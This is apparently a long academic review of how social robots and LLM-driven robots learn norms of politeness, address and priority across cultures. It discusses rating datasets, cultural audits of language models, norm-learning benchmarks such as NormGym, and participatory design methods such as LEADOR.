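Learning from correction relies on people objecting when the robot breaks a norm, and only then. Some people say nothing when the robot addresses them with an unwanted "Sie", the formal German "you". Others correct the robot because of a personal preference, which it may then apply to everybody.

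### Training on rated examples

Researchers can also collect many judgements from people in advance and train a program to predict them. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) introduced a dataset for this purpose called MANNERS-DB. It consists of simulated pictures of a Pepper robot in a home, which vary in the number of people and other details. For each scene, people rated how appropriate it would be for the robot to do things such as vacuuming or carrying warm food.

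According to *GRACE* (2024), the dataset has 750 scenes and 11,050 annotations, or about 15 per scene, with ratings from 1 to 5. A larger version, MANNERS-DB+, has 1,000 scenes for each of three robots and nine actions, with ratings from 9,238 people. Both datasets describe each scene with 29 features, including how many people there are, which way they face and whether music is playing.

Tjomsland and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on the ratings. This kind of network learns a range of likely values for each of its internal settings, rather than the single value an ordinary network learns, so it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are. They report that the network predicted the ratings with satisfactory precision.

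Researchers are still building on these ratings. *Mind the Context* (2026) combines MANNERS-DB+ with office scenes and trains a program on one setting after another to see whether it can learn new ones without forgetting the old. *StARS* (2026) treats choosing an action as a problem for a recommender system, the kind of program that suggests films based on ratings. It also uses a dataset of ratings of how robots move around people. GRACE uses a language model together with the reasons people gave for their scores. The reasons help because a low score for vacuuming could mean that someone is asleep or that people are talking, and the robot should act differently in each case.

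Training on ratings assumes that the raters resemble the people the robot will meet, and that it makes sense to combine their scores. *Mind the Context* averages all the ratings of an action in a scene into one number. Ten ratings of 3 therefore give the same result as five ratings of 1 and five of 5, although in the second case half the raters find the action unacceptable. Averaging removes this disagreement from the training data, so the program can't learn that a scene is controversial. Recommender systems often predict what a particular user will like, so a similar approach could in principle distinguish between such groups.

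The nine actions also cover only a narrow range of manners. Eight are chores, such as mopping and carrying drinks, and the ninth is starting a conversation. The ratings can help a robot decide whether to speak to someone on the sofa, but not whether to use the informal "du" or the formal "Sie" in German.

### Can a robot learn its norms without any fixed rules?

Roesler, Bagheri and Aly (2023), in *Toward Understanding the Effects of Socially Aware Robot Behavior*, surveyed researchers about how following social norms changes people's view of a robot and what makes a good test of such behaviour. They also held an interactive session on whether designers can program socially normative behaviour or robots must learn it by interacting with humans. In their announcement for a 2021 workshop at the robotics conference RO-MAN, they had already called it essential that robots learn and adapt, because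 norms differ so much between cultures and social groups.

A robot that learns norms from people may still need fixed rules, even if it shouldn't rely on them alone. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued in 2017 that norms inferred from behaviour alone cannot be inspected or justified. According to Malle and colleagues, the three proposed combining machine learning with explicit statements of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. If a passenger asks why a robot passed so close to her, a robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning can report that the path had the highest expected reward, but it has no rule that she could read and dispute. Telling her that other people walk that close would not justify the path, because people can share bad habits.

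The first half of this objection applies to some kinds of learning more than others. Pepper's norms fit in a small table, where anyone can see that they permit it to talk loudly in kitchens. The second half applies to every kind of learning. Although a norm learned by asking or from ratings is easier to trace, the robot still has it only because some people said so.

In a later article, Arnold and Scheutz add that a robot needs to grasp the spirit of a norm, which requires common-sense reasoning as well as data. For example, a robot that has learned to whisper in libraries should still shout if there is a fire, even if it has never observed one.

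Hurtado and colleagues describe one way to combine the two approaches. The robot learns from people how good each action is, but may choose only actions that satisfy certain constraints, such as keeping to the right. Suppose it has learned from hurried commuters that walking between two people talking is worth 8 and going round them is worth 6. A constraint against walking between them rules that out, so the robot goes round. Passengers can read the constraint even if they can't read the learned values.

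A fixed rule can also introduce a bias that learning never removes. Hurtado and colleagues examine a system that gives each pedestrian a comfort zone based on their gender, distance from the robot and familiarity with it. The robot adjusts the zones according to people's emotional reactions, but only by changing the familiarity factor. Another rule never allows the nearer of two zones for women, so the robot keeps its distance even from a woman who is happy for it to come close.

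Learning from behaviour carries the same danger, but it is harder to see. If people in a station keep their distance from passengers of a certain ethnic group, a robot that imitates them will do so too. Hurtado and colleagues therefore propose a second stage, called relearning, in which a program checks the robot's decisions for systematic bias while it is in use and updates how the robot moves if it finds any. For example, they consider it acceptable for a robot to move more slowly around older people than around young ones, but not to change its speed according to race.

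The robot can't learn this distinction by watching the passengers whose behaviour caused the bias, so somebody has to give it the rule. Hurtado and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard measure of fairness for how robots move. Checking whether the robot keeps farther away from Black passengers than from white ones also requires the robot or its operator to record each passenger's apparent race, which many people would not want a robot to do.

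## Whose manners does a language model bring to a robot?

An LLM-driven robot gets its speech or decisions from a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of it. The robot has manners before anyone in the station or care home has taught it any. If its maker gives the model no rule about when to use the informal "du" or the formal "Sie", the robot will still use one of them when it greets a German traveller. Which one it uses depends on how people wrote in the text the model was trained on.

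### Text, raters and prompts

In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts it whenever the prediction is poor. German business letters mostly use the formal "Sie" and chat forums mostly use the informal "du", so a model that predicts both well has learned something about where each belongs, although nobody gave it a rule. But it can learn only from what people write, and they leave out much of everyday behaviour. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a stranger's toothbrush, which people rarely forbid in writing. Communities that publish little also give the model less to learn from.

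In later training, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the answers they prefer. If the raters like first names, the model will use more of them. The group behind such judgements can be narrow. According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Delphi, a research model that judges everyday conduct, learned from 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Raters also give their own preferences, which may differ from what their group expects. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, object that such training aligns a model with individuals, or with averages over them, and fixes the target in advance, while groups keep changing their norms.

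The last source is the prompt, the text that the robot's software sends to the model with each request. It can contain the maker's instructions ("Address adults as 'Sie'"), a description of what the camera sees, and the conversation so far. Robot constitutions also reach the model through the prompt.

A robot maker that buys access to a commercial model controls little besides the prompt. It can choose between models and sometimes train one further on its own examples, but the model's developer chose the training text and the people who rated the model's answers. A railway that buys a finished robot may not even control the prompt. Google DeepMind has more control because it develops both the Gemini models and the robot software that runs on them.

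### Whom should the robot help first?

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether models change a robot's priorities from country to country as people's own priorities change. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot can help only one side first and the other side suffers for it. Three are about numbers, three about age and three about status:

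| Setting | Many or few | Young or old | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Three dementia patients or one | A child or a grandparent, both distressed | A chief executive or a homeless patient in rehabilitation |
| Education | Five failing students or two | A younger or an older student after a laboratory accident | A science champion or an ordinary student who needs a robotics kit |
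| Services | Three wheelchair users or one in a hotel evacuation | A young jobless adult or an older adult with chronic needs, both seeking welfare | A celebrity or an ordinary traveller who needs a new ticket |

Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. The prompts came in four styles, and each model answered each version 100 times, for a total of 4 × 4 × 9 × 4 × 100 = 57,600 decisions.

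For comparison, Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each of 117 countries has a score for each preference, from 0 for the country where it is weakest to 1 for the country where it is strongest. The United States scores 0.68 for sparing more people, and Japan scores 0. People in all four countries on balance favoured the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, so Japan's score of 0 doesn't mean that its participants were indifferent.

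A score of 0.68 is not a percentage of choices, so the audit compares only rankings. If a model puts the larger group first more often in English than in Japanese, that pair of countries matches the Moral Machine. If it does so less often, the pair is a mismatch, and if the rates are equal, it is a tie. The measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is

τ = (matches − mismatches) / all pairs

τ is 1 if every pair matches and −1 if every pair is reversed. Over 864 pairs, τ was 0.086, or about 74 more matching pairs than reversed ones, so the models hardly followed the differences between countries.

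The models often gave the same answer for different countries. In the scenarios about numbers, Ng and Kasneci found no difference between countries in nearly half of the results, and for GPT-4o in 40 out of 48. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models answering Moral Machine questions in earlier studies similarly had almost fixed preferences where people were divided.

The choice of model mattered greatly. Mistral Large reached a τ of 0.315, while the other three stayed close to zero. In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person in 3 per cent of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in 90 per cent. GPT-4o usually put the homeless patient before the chief executive, but the celebrity before the ordinary traveller. A railway that switched models could therefore reverse whom its robot serves first without anyone deciding that it should.

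### Did the models fit Western countries better?

Ng and Kasneci conclude that the models fitted the American and Mexican conditions nearly twice as well as the Chinese and Japanese ones. The table below regroups their figures. Each result comes from 100 answers by one model to one scenario, in one language and with one style of prompt.

| Country | Right ranking, same leaning as people | Right ranking, opposite leaning | No difference between countries | Wrong ranking |
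|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 8% | 28% | 33% |
| Mexico | 32% | 8% | 28% | 32% |
| China | 19% | 18% | 31% | 33% |
| Japan | 17% | 27% | 26% | 29% |

The conclusion depends on the first column. A result is a good fit only if it ranks the country correctly and the model also favours, on balance, the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status. If only the ranking counts, the first two columns add up to 39 per cent for the United States, 40 for Mexico, 37 for China and 44 for Japan, so the Western advantage disappears.

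Many of the good results in English and Spanish also came from rigid answers. In 62 of those 90 results, the model chose the same side at least 96 times out of 100. A model that always puts the larger group first will seem to suit a country where people strongly prefer larger groups, even if it has learned nothing about that country.

In the Chinese version of the welfare scenario, the results leaned the other way, with 13 of 16 favouring the older adult. This isn't clearly a mistake either, because the older adult also had chronic needs and the models may have responded to need rather than age. The audit is good evidence that these models missed differences between countries, but weaker evidence that they served Western users better.

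### Which prompts helped?

The four styles of prompt build on each other, and only the last one clearly helped:

- The plain prompt described the robot's role and the dilemma (τ = 0.051).
- The second added the country and said that the robot mainly served local citizens (also 0.051).
- The third also told the model to reason step by step (−0.079).
- The fourth also gave examples of what people in that country tend to prefer, and said that they sometimes choose otherwise (0.319).

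Naming the country didn't help, so a robot maker can't rely on "You are in Japan" to give a robot Japanese priorities. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more varied, but often in the wrong direction.

Ng and Kasneci wrote the examples in the fourth prompt to agree with each country's Moral Machine scores. They doubt that the models were just following these hints, because the gains were so uneven. The share of results with the right ranking rose from 31 to 81 per cent on status but fell from 46 to 25 per cent on numbers, and GPT-4o did not improve overall. This is evidence that hints sometimes fail, but not that the gains had any other cause. For a robot maker, the fourth prompt is a fixed norm, since somebody has to know the local preference and write it down.

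The benchmark is based on choices about car crashes, and someone who would spare a child in a crash might still let a grandparent go first with a companion robot. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that they cannot check whether the rankings carry over to robots. They always listed the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status first, and models can favour whichever option comes first. They tested for this bias by subtracting the same amount from every result, but that leaves the ranking of countries almost unchanged however large the bias is. They also note that 64 of the 302 completely fixed results favoured the second option, which is better evidence that order doesn't explain everything.

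The audit measures priorities, not politeness. A robot could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by serving people in a fair order but addressing them all with the informal "du". The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores may not apply to a robot bought today. Ng and Kasneci have released their prompts, so anyone can repeat the test with newer models.

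### Manners in conversation

Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to manners in *Cultural Compass*. They separated norms between people, which a model should respect when it gives advice, from norms that apply to the model's own conversation with a user. They created 40 prompts for each norm in an existing collection from many countries, and some of the prompts encouraged the model to break the norm. One LLM then identified the norms that applied to each prompt, and another judged whether the answer broke them.

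When the prompt did not name the country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms of conversation in 23 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 11 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 5 per cent. Naming the country changed these rates by at most one percentage point. All three models broke fewer norms from Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than from China or South Korea. A language model judged the violations, and no human experts checked its judgements. If that model is also more accurate on Western norms, it may have missed violations of other norms or flagged some that did not occur.

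Cheng and colleagues treat norms about physical actions, such as how to behave in a restaurant, as norms between people only, because a chatbot doesn't act physically. But a robot does, and may well work as a waiter, so it has to follow many norms that a chatbot only has to know about. A language model's good score in conversation therefore measures only part of the social behavior a robot needs.

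An LLM can also be polite in the wrong way. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhao and Hawkins, which found that models rely heavily on negative politeness, such as hedging, even where people prefer a friendlier approach. A robot with this tendency would apologise to people who would rather hear "Let's make some room for everyone". The study covered only English.

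Mehta and colleagues tested the effect of users' manners by sending polite and rude prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish to five language models. They scored 22,500 answers for qualities such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts improved the answers by up to 11 per cent, but the best style depended on the language. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. The study did not test robots, but if its results carry over to them, a traveller could get worse directions for being curt, or for being polite in a way that suits another language.

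### Which mug, and what is happening in the picture?

A robot sometimes needs norms to understand a request. If someone in a kitchen asks for "a mug" and one mug is clean while two contain old coffee, the robot should bring the clean one, unless the person is washing up, in which case it should bring a dirty one. Abrams and colleagues built a test of 9,000 written scenes like this. Twelve models picked the expected object an average of 44 per cent of the time. When the prompt also listed the relevant norms, the average rose to 70.5 per cent, and the best model, GPT-4.1, went from 57 to 99.6 per cent.

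The low scores are less bad than they look, because the requests were ambiguous for people too. Abrams and colleagues had asked 210 people about the scenes behind the test. In the scenes they kept, about half of the responses named only the expected object, and another third named it along with others. A score of 57 per cent may therefore reflect unclear requests as much as missing norms. A real robot could also ask "Which mug?", which the test did not allow. The large gain from the list still suggests that a model can apply a norm it would not have produced on its own.

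A robot usually has to recognise a situation from its camera rather than from a description. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories, and on the same stories as comic strips, about five familiar norms such as knocking before entering and giving up a seat to an older person. The models answered 95.3 per cent of the questions correctly from the text and 83.6 per cent from the pictures. Some of the drop probably came from the drawings, since it is hard to show in a comic strip that a bystander is praising someone. In both forms, the models did worst on stories in which someone scolds the bystanders for not scolding the offender. The models tested are older ones, and results on five well-known norms are little evidence of how models handle local customs.

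### Different manners for different people

An LLM can also treat people differently because of who they are. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, an earlier study, found that an existing robotics program recognised images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. But its tasks had little to do with what social robots usually do. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests LLMs on more typical decisions, including how close a robot should come to someone, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and whom to help at home. According to Ng and Kasneci, the models were more likely to discriminate against some groups than others.

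Distance and facial expression are ordinary manners, so a bias in them is easy to overlook. If a robot stops a little farther from some passengers and smiles at them less, each of them may assume it treats everyone that way. The maker can reduce the risk by having the software that describes the camera image leave a person's apparent ethnicity or religion out of the prompt. The model then can't respond to those labels, but it may still react to a name or a dialect.

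Azeem and colleagues also warn that LLMs can produce violent or illegal content, and that companies already demonstrate LLM-driven robots with real people. They argue for routine risk assessments before such robots go into use.

### Learning a hidden norm from other agents

A model's training cannot cover every local custom. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new care home employee who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is acceptable to change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these customs down, so a care robot would have to learn them as the employee does, by watching others and noticing when they disapprove.

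Two studies from late 2026 test whether LLMs can. Both use arbitrary norms, so that a model can't succeed by remembering its training text.

In *Reading the Room*, from October, a newcomer LLM agent discusses 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two other agents. The other two follow a hidden norm, such as including a star in every message or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the newcomer breaks the norm, they answer only "No response", so it loses their help with the questions. The newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

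A newcomer that had only a memory of recent discussions hardly ever learned the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's messages before it sent them, and tested four versions. One edited the message to resemble those of the other agents. Another first wrote down what the norm seemed to be. A third compared messages that got a reply with messages that didn't, and a fourth kept notes on what each agent seemed to expect. The newcomer did best with the simple editing version, following the norm 61 per cent of the time. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the component, averaged 69 per cent across all four versions, and two weaker models averaged about 35 per cent.

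How often the agents followed a norm depended heavily on what it was. On average, they followed norms about adding a symbol or fixed phrase 61 per cent of the time, but norms about using a word an exact number of times only 17 per cent. They followed the norm of opening with a greeting 31 per cent of the time and that of closing with a farewell 47 per cent. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, one model did so 62 per cent of the time for "gramblix" but only 1.6 per cent for "zorbax", although the two norms are equally simple.

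### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn and colleagues also gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the better they followed the norm, the more habits they copied. In one case the real norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the component wrote that every message must contain the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". A care-home robot with this weakness might learn the staff's norm of knocking before entering but also copy one nurse's habit of calling everyone "darling".

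Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying has a downside for them. To test whether LLMs would too, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. The newcomers did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half.

Part of this copying comes from the design, because the model's instructions in the simple editing version are to match the patterns in the other agents' messages. The versions in which the model looks for the enforced rule are a fairer test, and there it copied somewhat less, but still a lot. The newcomer also had only two other agents to observe, so it had little chance to see that a habit belonged to one individual.

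### NormGym

NormGym, from November, replaces conversation with movement. A newcomer runs errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, in a simplified café, shop or post office drawn as a grid, alongside five to nine other agents. The hidden norm may forbid one of the doors, require a pause after certain moves, make agents queue in a zigzag, or set the order in which they take seats. If the newcomer or another agent breaks the norm, a red X that everyone can see appears on it.

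The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and updates a written guess about it along the way. It then runs two new errands using its final guess. A run succeeds only if the newcomer completes both errands without violating the norm.

| Newcomer | Success, same layout | Success, new layout | Errands completed, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
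| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The errands were easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed a norm when the researchers stated it, but it had difficulty working out a norm it had not been told. What the models learned mostly carried over to a new layout, so they had not just memorised particular squares. Four smaller open models almost never succeeded.

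The human figure is too high for a direct comparison. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best. The result shows that people can solve the task, but the average person would have scored lower.

The models' guesses about the rules improved most after they got a red X for their own violation, less after another agent got one, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but kept the guess until it got a red X itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on watching others and their own mistakes equally.

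The way memory worked in the experiment may have contributed to this. The models had a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so evidence of correct behaviour soon disappeared. But this can't explain why they learned less from other agents' violations, which were in the permanent record. And in the run with the 173 moves, ten steps would have contained about 30 of them on average, which should have been enough to reject the guess.

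Further training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms and tested it on other norms from the same family. The most effective training combined choosing permitted moves with judging other agents' moves, and it raised the model's success rate from zero to 13.7 per cent. Even with this training, the model learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

Li and colleagues' results on copying are more encouraging than those of *Reading the Room*. They took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. The two results don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues tested a stronger model on norms it could already learn, and a red X on the offender is a much clearer signal than "No response".

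### What carries over to a robot?

The model's word choice carries over most directly, because the model writes what the robot says. If it tends to use "du" in a chat window, it will probably do the same at the station unless the prompt specifies another form of address.

The ability to follow stated norms should carry over too, though less completely. Models did far better when they had the norm in writing, both in NormGym and in the test with the mugs. But those tests used simulations or text, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models that behaved well in written tests often failed when they controlled a simulated robot. Ng and Kasneci also point out that long reasoning is impractical when someone is waiting for a spoken answer.

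Learning on the spot will probably be harder for a robot than for the agents in these tests. People in a waiting room fall silent, step back or exchange a glance instead of displaying a red X, and the robot has to notice this through its camera and work out what caused it. They may also disagree with each other or follow different norms, while NormGym has one fixed norm and scripted agents whose judgments never change. A robot that learns mainly from its own violations also has to offend people before it improves.

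The tests are harder than real life in one respect, because they include customs, such as queuing in a zigzag, that few care homes have. Most care homes have customs that resemble those of other care homes, and a model's training text will describe many of them. A robot would therefore start with better guesses than a newcomer in NormGym, at least among people whose customs are common in that text. It would have the most left to learn among people who write little, or who write in languages that make up little of the text.

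Until models get better at learning by observation, it is safer to put the local norms in the prompt. The robot's maker can write them in, but it has to learn them from the residents and staff, who know, for example, when Mrs Yamada's neighbours expect the television to be off.

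## How do users take part in setting the norms?

When care-home staff tell a robot's maker what time the television should be off, the maker decides what to do with that information. People can also have a larger part in setting a robot's norms. The table shows four degrees of participation, using the Berlin station robot's choice between "du" and "Sie" as an example.

| Degree of participation | What passengers or staff might do | Who makes the final decision |
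|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Say in a survey or interview which form they prefer | The railway |
| Designing together | Write the greeting with the designers in a workshop | Both sides in principle, but engineers turn the result into software |
| Teaching the robot | Approve or overrule the robot's choices while it greets people | The teacher, within the set of actions the engineers have built |
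| Keeping the power to change it | Switch from "du" to "Sie" a year later | Whoever still controls the settings |

*LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) describes participatory design as typically giving participants the same authority as the researchers. A railway's passenger survey doesn't give passengers that authority, because the railway writes the questions and can ignore the answers.

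### Why involve users at all?

Much of the work on participation in robotics builds on an argument in Selma Šabanović's *Robots in society, society in robots* (2010). Between 2005 and 2007, Šabanović interviewed 40 robotics researchers and spent time at research institutes in Japan and the United States. The dominant view was that engineers invent things and society adapts to them. Šabanović compares this view with the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "science finds, industry applies, man conforms".

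A researcher in Osaka said that people could once ask anyone nearby for directions, but city dwellers now find it hard to ask each other. The researcher's solution was a humanlike robot in the station. Šabanović objects that plans like this treat a social change as a reason to build a robot, without examining what caused the change or whether the robot might make it worse. Berlin's guide robot is open to the same objection, since travellers who can ask a robot have less need to ask each other.

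Šabanović proposes the idea of mutual shaping, in which designers build their assumptions about social life into a robot and the robot then changes how people live. For example, in some households that got a Roomba robot vacuum, teenagers and men who had not cleaned before began to help. Designers' assumptions can also be wrong. At a conference in 2005, a robot called GRACE had to find a person in a pink hat by asking people for directions. Its designers had expected people to approach it one at a time, but most preferred to approach in groups.

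If designers' assumptions shape a robot from the start, users need to take part early. By the time a robot is finished, its makers have spent the money and settled their disagreements, so users can only react to it. The interviews are good evidence of how roboticists talked twenty years ago, but only projects that involve users can show whether they would give a robot better social norms.

### Designing with older adults who have depression

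Lee, Šabanović and colleagues (2017), in *Steps Toward Participatory Design of Social Robots*, drew lessons from a project in which older adults with depression and their therapists helped develop ideas for robots. The researchers wanted the older adults to act as designers rather than consumers. They also aimed for mutual learning, in which participants learn what robots can do and researchers learn about participants' lives.

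In the project's first round, five older adults from rural Indiana, aged 58 to 71, gave interviews at home, as did five staff members of the organisation that treated them. Four of the older adults came to a first workshop and three to a second, because poor health kept the others away. At the first workshop, they watched videos of robots and tried out some robots. They liked Paro, a robotic seal, best, and disliked the idea of programming a robot themselves.

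In the second workshop, the researchers therefore drew the robots themselves while participants described what they wanted. Rogers, Kadylak and Bayles (2022), in *Maximizing the Benefits of Participatory Design for Human–Robot Interaction Research*, recommend this method for people who find drawing difficult.

All three participants rejected the first drawing, a robotic coffee pot, as not humanlike enough. They wanted a robot that would keep them company, discuss television programmes, come along on walks and need hardly any maintenance. Some of their ideas were about manners, such as a talking version of Paro that would wish them good morning. A man who had trouble with his anger wanted a robot that would tell him bluntly to pull himself together. According to Brown and Levinson's theory, that is a serious threat to his face. A designer who relied on the theory would have written something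 gentler, but the man was in a better position to know what would help him.

Only a set of drawings changed in this round, because nobody built the robot. The talking seal also suggests that participants' ideas depended on which robots the researchers had shown them.

People may also change their minds about what they want from a robot once they live with one. Randall, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *More than just friends*, lent Paro for a month to ten women with depression, aged 56 to 67, and held group discussions before and after. Some of the women's requests changed after they had used the robot. Companionship, which the earlier participants had wanted most, was not enough to keep many of the women interested in the long term. A daily "good morning" that sounds pleasant in a workshop needs a similar trial. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) proposes a method for such work, in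 which a robot's interactions with older adults are designed on site.

In 2024, Bennett, Stanojević and colleagues held three sets of workshops with people living with depression and with clinicians, and produced guidelines for a personalised therapeutic robot. Guidelines leave the decisions to whoever builds the robot, and many projects stop around there. Of the 26 participatory studies with older adults that Rogers and colleagues reviewed, 17 held workshops, but only about a fifth of those included a stage for prototypes or presentations. One project that went further began with drawings by residents of an assisted-living facility and led to a prototype robot that reminded them about meals, which had been the staff's job.

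### How LEADOR works

LEADOR (Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots) is a method that extends participation to the robot's final behaviour. The experts are people who know the work the robot will do, such as teachers or therapists. Winkle had earlier found that therapists respond to patients largely by intuition and can't easily turn this into rules. Under LEADOR, the expert therefore shows the robot what to do during real encounters.

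The method has five steps, which Winkle and colleagues illustrate with a Pepper robot that coached runners in a university gym:

1. The researchers and the expert define the problem. Here the researchers had already chosen Couch to 5K, a running programme for beginners from Britain's National Health Service. They did mock training sessions with a fitness instructor, who visited their laboratory in return.
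2. They design the encounter. Pepper would lead the sessions, while the instructor watched from a distance and stepped in if someone's safety required it.
3. They specify what the robot can perceive and do. The running programme fixed when people ran and walked. The instructor helped to choose Pepper's social actions, including praise, time reminders, asking how the runner was, and leaning towards or away from them. The researchers told him which of his wishes they could build.
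4. The engineers build the software. The instructor supplied everything that Pepper would say.
5. The robot starts work, and the expert teaches it on the job.

During teaching, the program suggests an action, and the expert sees it on a screen before the robot does anything. The expert can let it go ahead, reject it or choose another action, and the program learns from each decision. Suppose a runner slows down and the program suggests praise. The expert rejects this and has Pepper ask whether the runner is all right. The next time someone slows down in a similar way, the program is more likely to suggest asking. Once the expert trusts the suggestions, the robot can act on them without approval, and the expert can go back to teaching whenever something needs to change.

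The agents in NormGym learned mostly from their own violations, whereas a robot trained with LEADOR can learn without offending anyone, because a human expert stops a bad suggestion before the runner hears it. But someone has to stand by and check every action until the robot is ready.

### The gym coach and the classroom tutor

The instructor and the researchers spent about 12.5 hours designing the coach together. Ten people then trained with it for up to 12 weeks, completing 232 sessions. The instructor taught Pepper during 151 of these. In 32 others, Pepper acted on what it had learned, and in the remaining 49 it followed ready-made rules based on the instructor's expertise.

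Winkle and colleagues report that Pepper behaved better after live teaching than when it followed the rules. It also treated different runners differently, as the instructor had. When the sessions became more demanding, the instructor asked for a cool-down period at the end. The researchers added one, and he taught Pepper how to behave during it. He thus had some power to change the robot after it had started work, but only with the researchers' help.

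The comparison favours live teaching over written rules, but it comes from a single instructor. He also helped judge the robot, which he had designed and taught and described as "more of a colleague than a tool".

At the end of the teaching phase, the instructor was still rejecting many of Pepper's suggestions, yet he approved of its behaviour when it acted alone soon afterwards. He explained that a suggestion could differ from what he would have said without being wrong. Some of his rejections may therefore have reflected his personal style, and the program could not distinguish these from rejections of real norm breaches. Winkle and colleagues also wonder whether the suggestions influenced what the teachers considered appropriate.

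The teaching method came from an earlier study in two schools by Senft and colleagues (2019). A small Nao robot gave hints, encouragement and congratulations to children aged 8 to 10 as they played a game about food chains. A psychologist taught the robot while it worked with 25 children. The study involved 75 children in all (a table in *LEADOR* lists more than 100) and compared a passive robot, the robot under the psychologist's supervision, and the robot acting alone.

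When the robot acted alone, it used its various actions about as often as it had under supervision, and with similar timing. For example, it tended to congratulate a child about two seconds after the child had made an animal eat something. Live teaching has an advantage here, because timing like this is hard to write down as a rule. However, the robot learned its manners from only one psychologist, and the researchers had designed the game and the list of actions without involving any teachers.

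Neither the runners nor the children helped to design their robot, which Winkle and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation. The runners did not know how much the instructor was controlling Pepper, and a runner who disliked it leaning towards her had to hope that he would notice. It made sense to start with the professional's view of good coaching or teaching, since both robots were meant to assist a professional, but the robots talk to the runners and children, whose face is at stake.

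The method could let users teach the robot. Winkle and colleagues suggest that an older person could teach a care robot at home, or teenagers could teach a robot meant for other teenagers. Björling and Rose tried something similar in 2019. One teenager operated a robot while another followed a script to tell it about a stressful experience. This let the researchers see how a teenager thinks a good listener should behave.

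### What goes wrong in practice

Astrid Weiss and Katta Spiel, in *Robots beyond Science Fiction* (2021), raise three difficulties with participatory design for robots. People's expectations come from science fiction, the parties have unequal power, and a robot that learns may stop behaving as users agreed it should. Other projects have run into all three.

Rogers and colleagues also report that films shape what older adults expect from robots, and that researchers often respond by showing them real robots first. This makes people's ideas more realistic, but it can also narrow them, as the talking seal suggests. Some developers prefer to wait until they have a mature prototype, but by then changes are expensive, as Šabanović describes.

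*Ethical, Legal & Participatory Concerns in the Development of Human-Robot Interaction* (Carros, Störzinger and colleagues, 2022) gives the best account of the everyday problems. For three years, Carros and colleagues followed eight German projects that developed robots for settings such as care homes, clinics and a supermarket. They relied largely on what the project staff told them and rarely say how often a problem occurred, so their work is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common it is.

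Participants' politeness made it harder to find out what they thought. Care-home residents tended to praise a robot in interviews, but care workers who had seen the same encounter gave a different account of what the residents liked and disliked. Residents who had come to know the researchers did not want to hurt their feelings. Nass and colleagues' computer experiment relied on the same kind of politeness. Residents who are too polite to complain about a robot's use of "du" will seem to have approved it.

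Carros and colleagues recommend building enough trust for people to criticise freely, but they also say that closeness to the researchers was part of the reason people were reluctant to. It may work better to ask care workers as well, or to have someone unconnected with the robot do the interviews.

Unequal power affected who took part and for how long. Some care homes selected the participants themselves, which tended to produce favourable opinions. Residents and staff dropped out for health or personal reasons, and their replacements could have quite different ideas. When the funding ended, participants often lost the robot altogether, even if they had spent three years helping to shape it. The universities had no money or staff to maintain it, and not every company involved wanted to turn it into a product.

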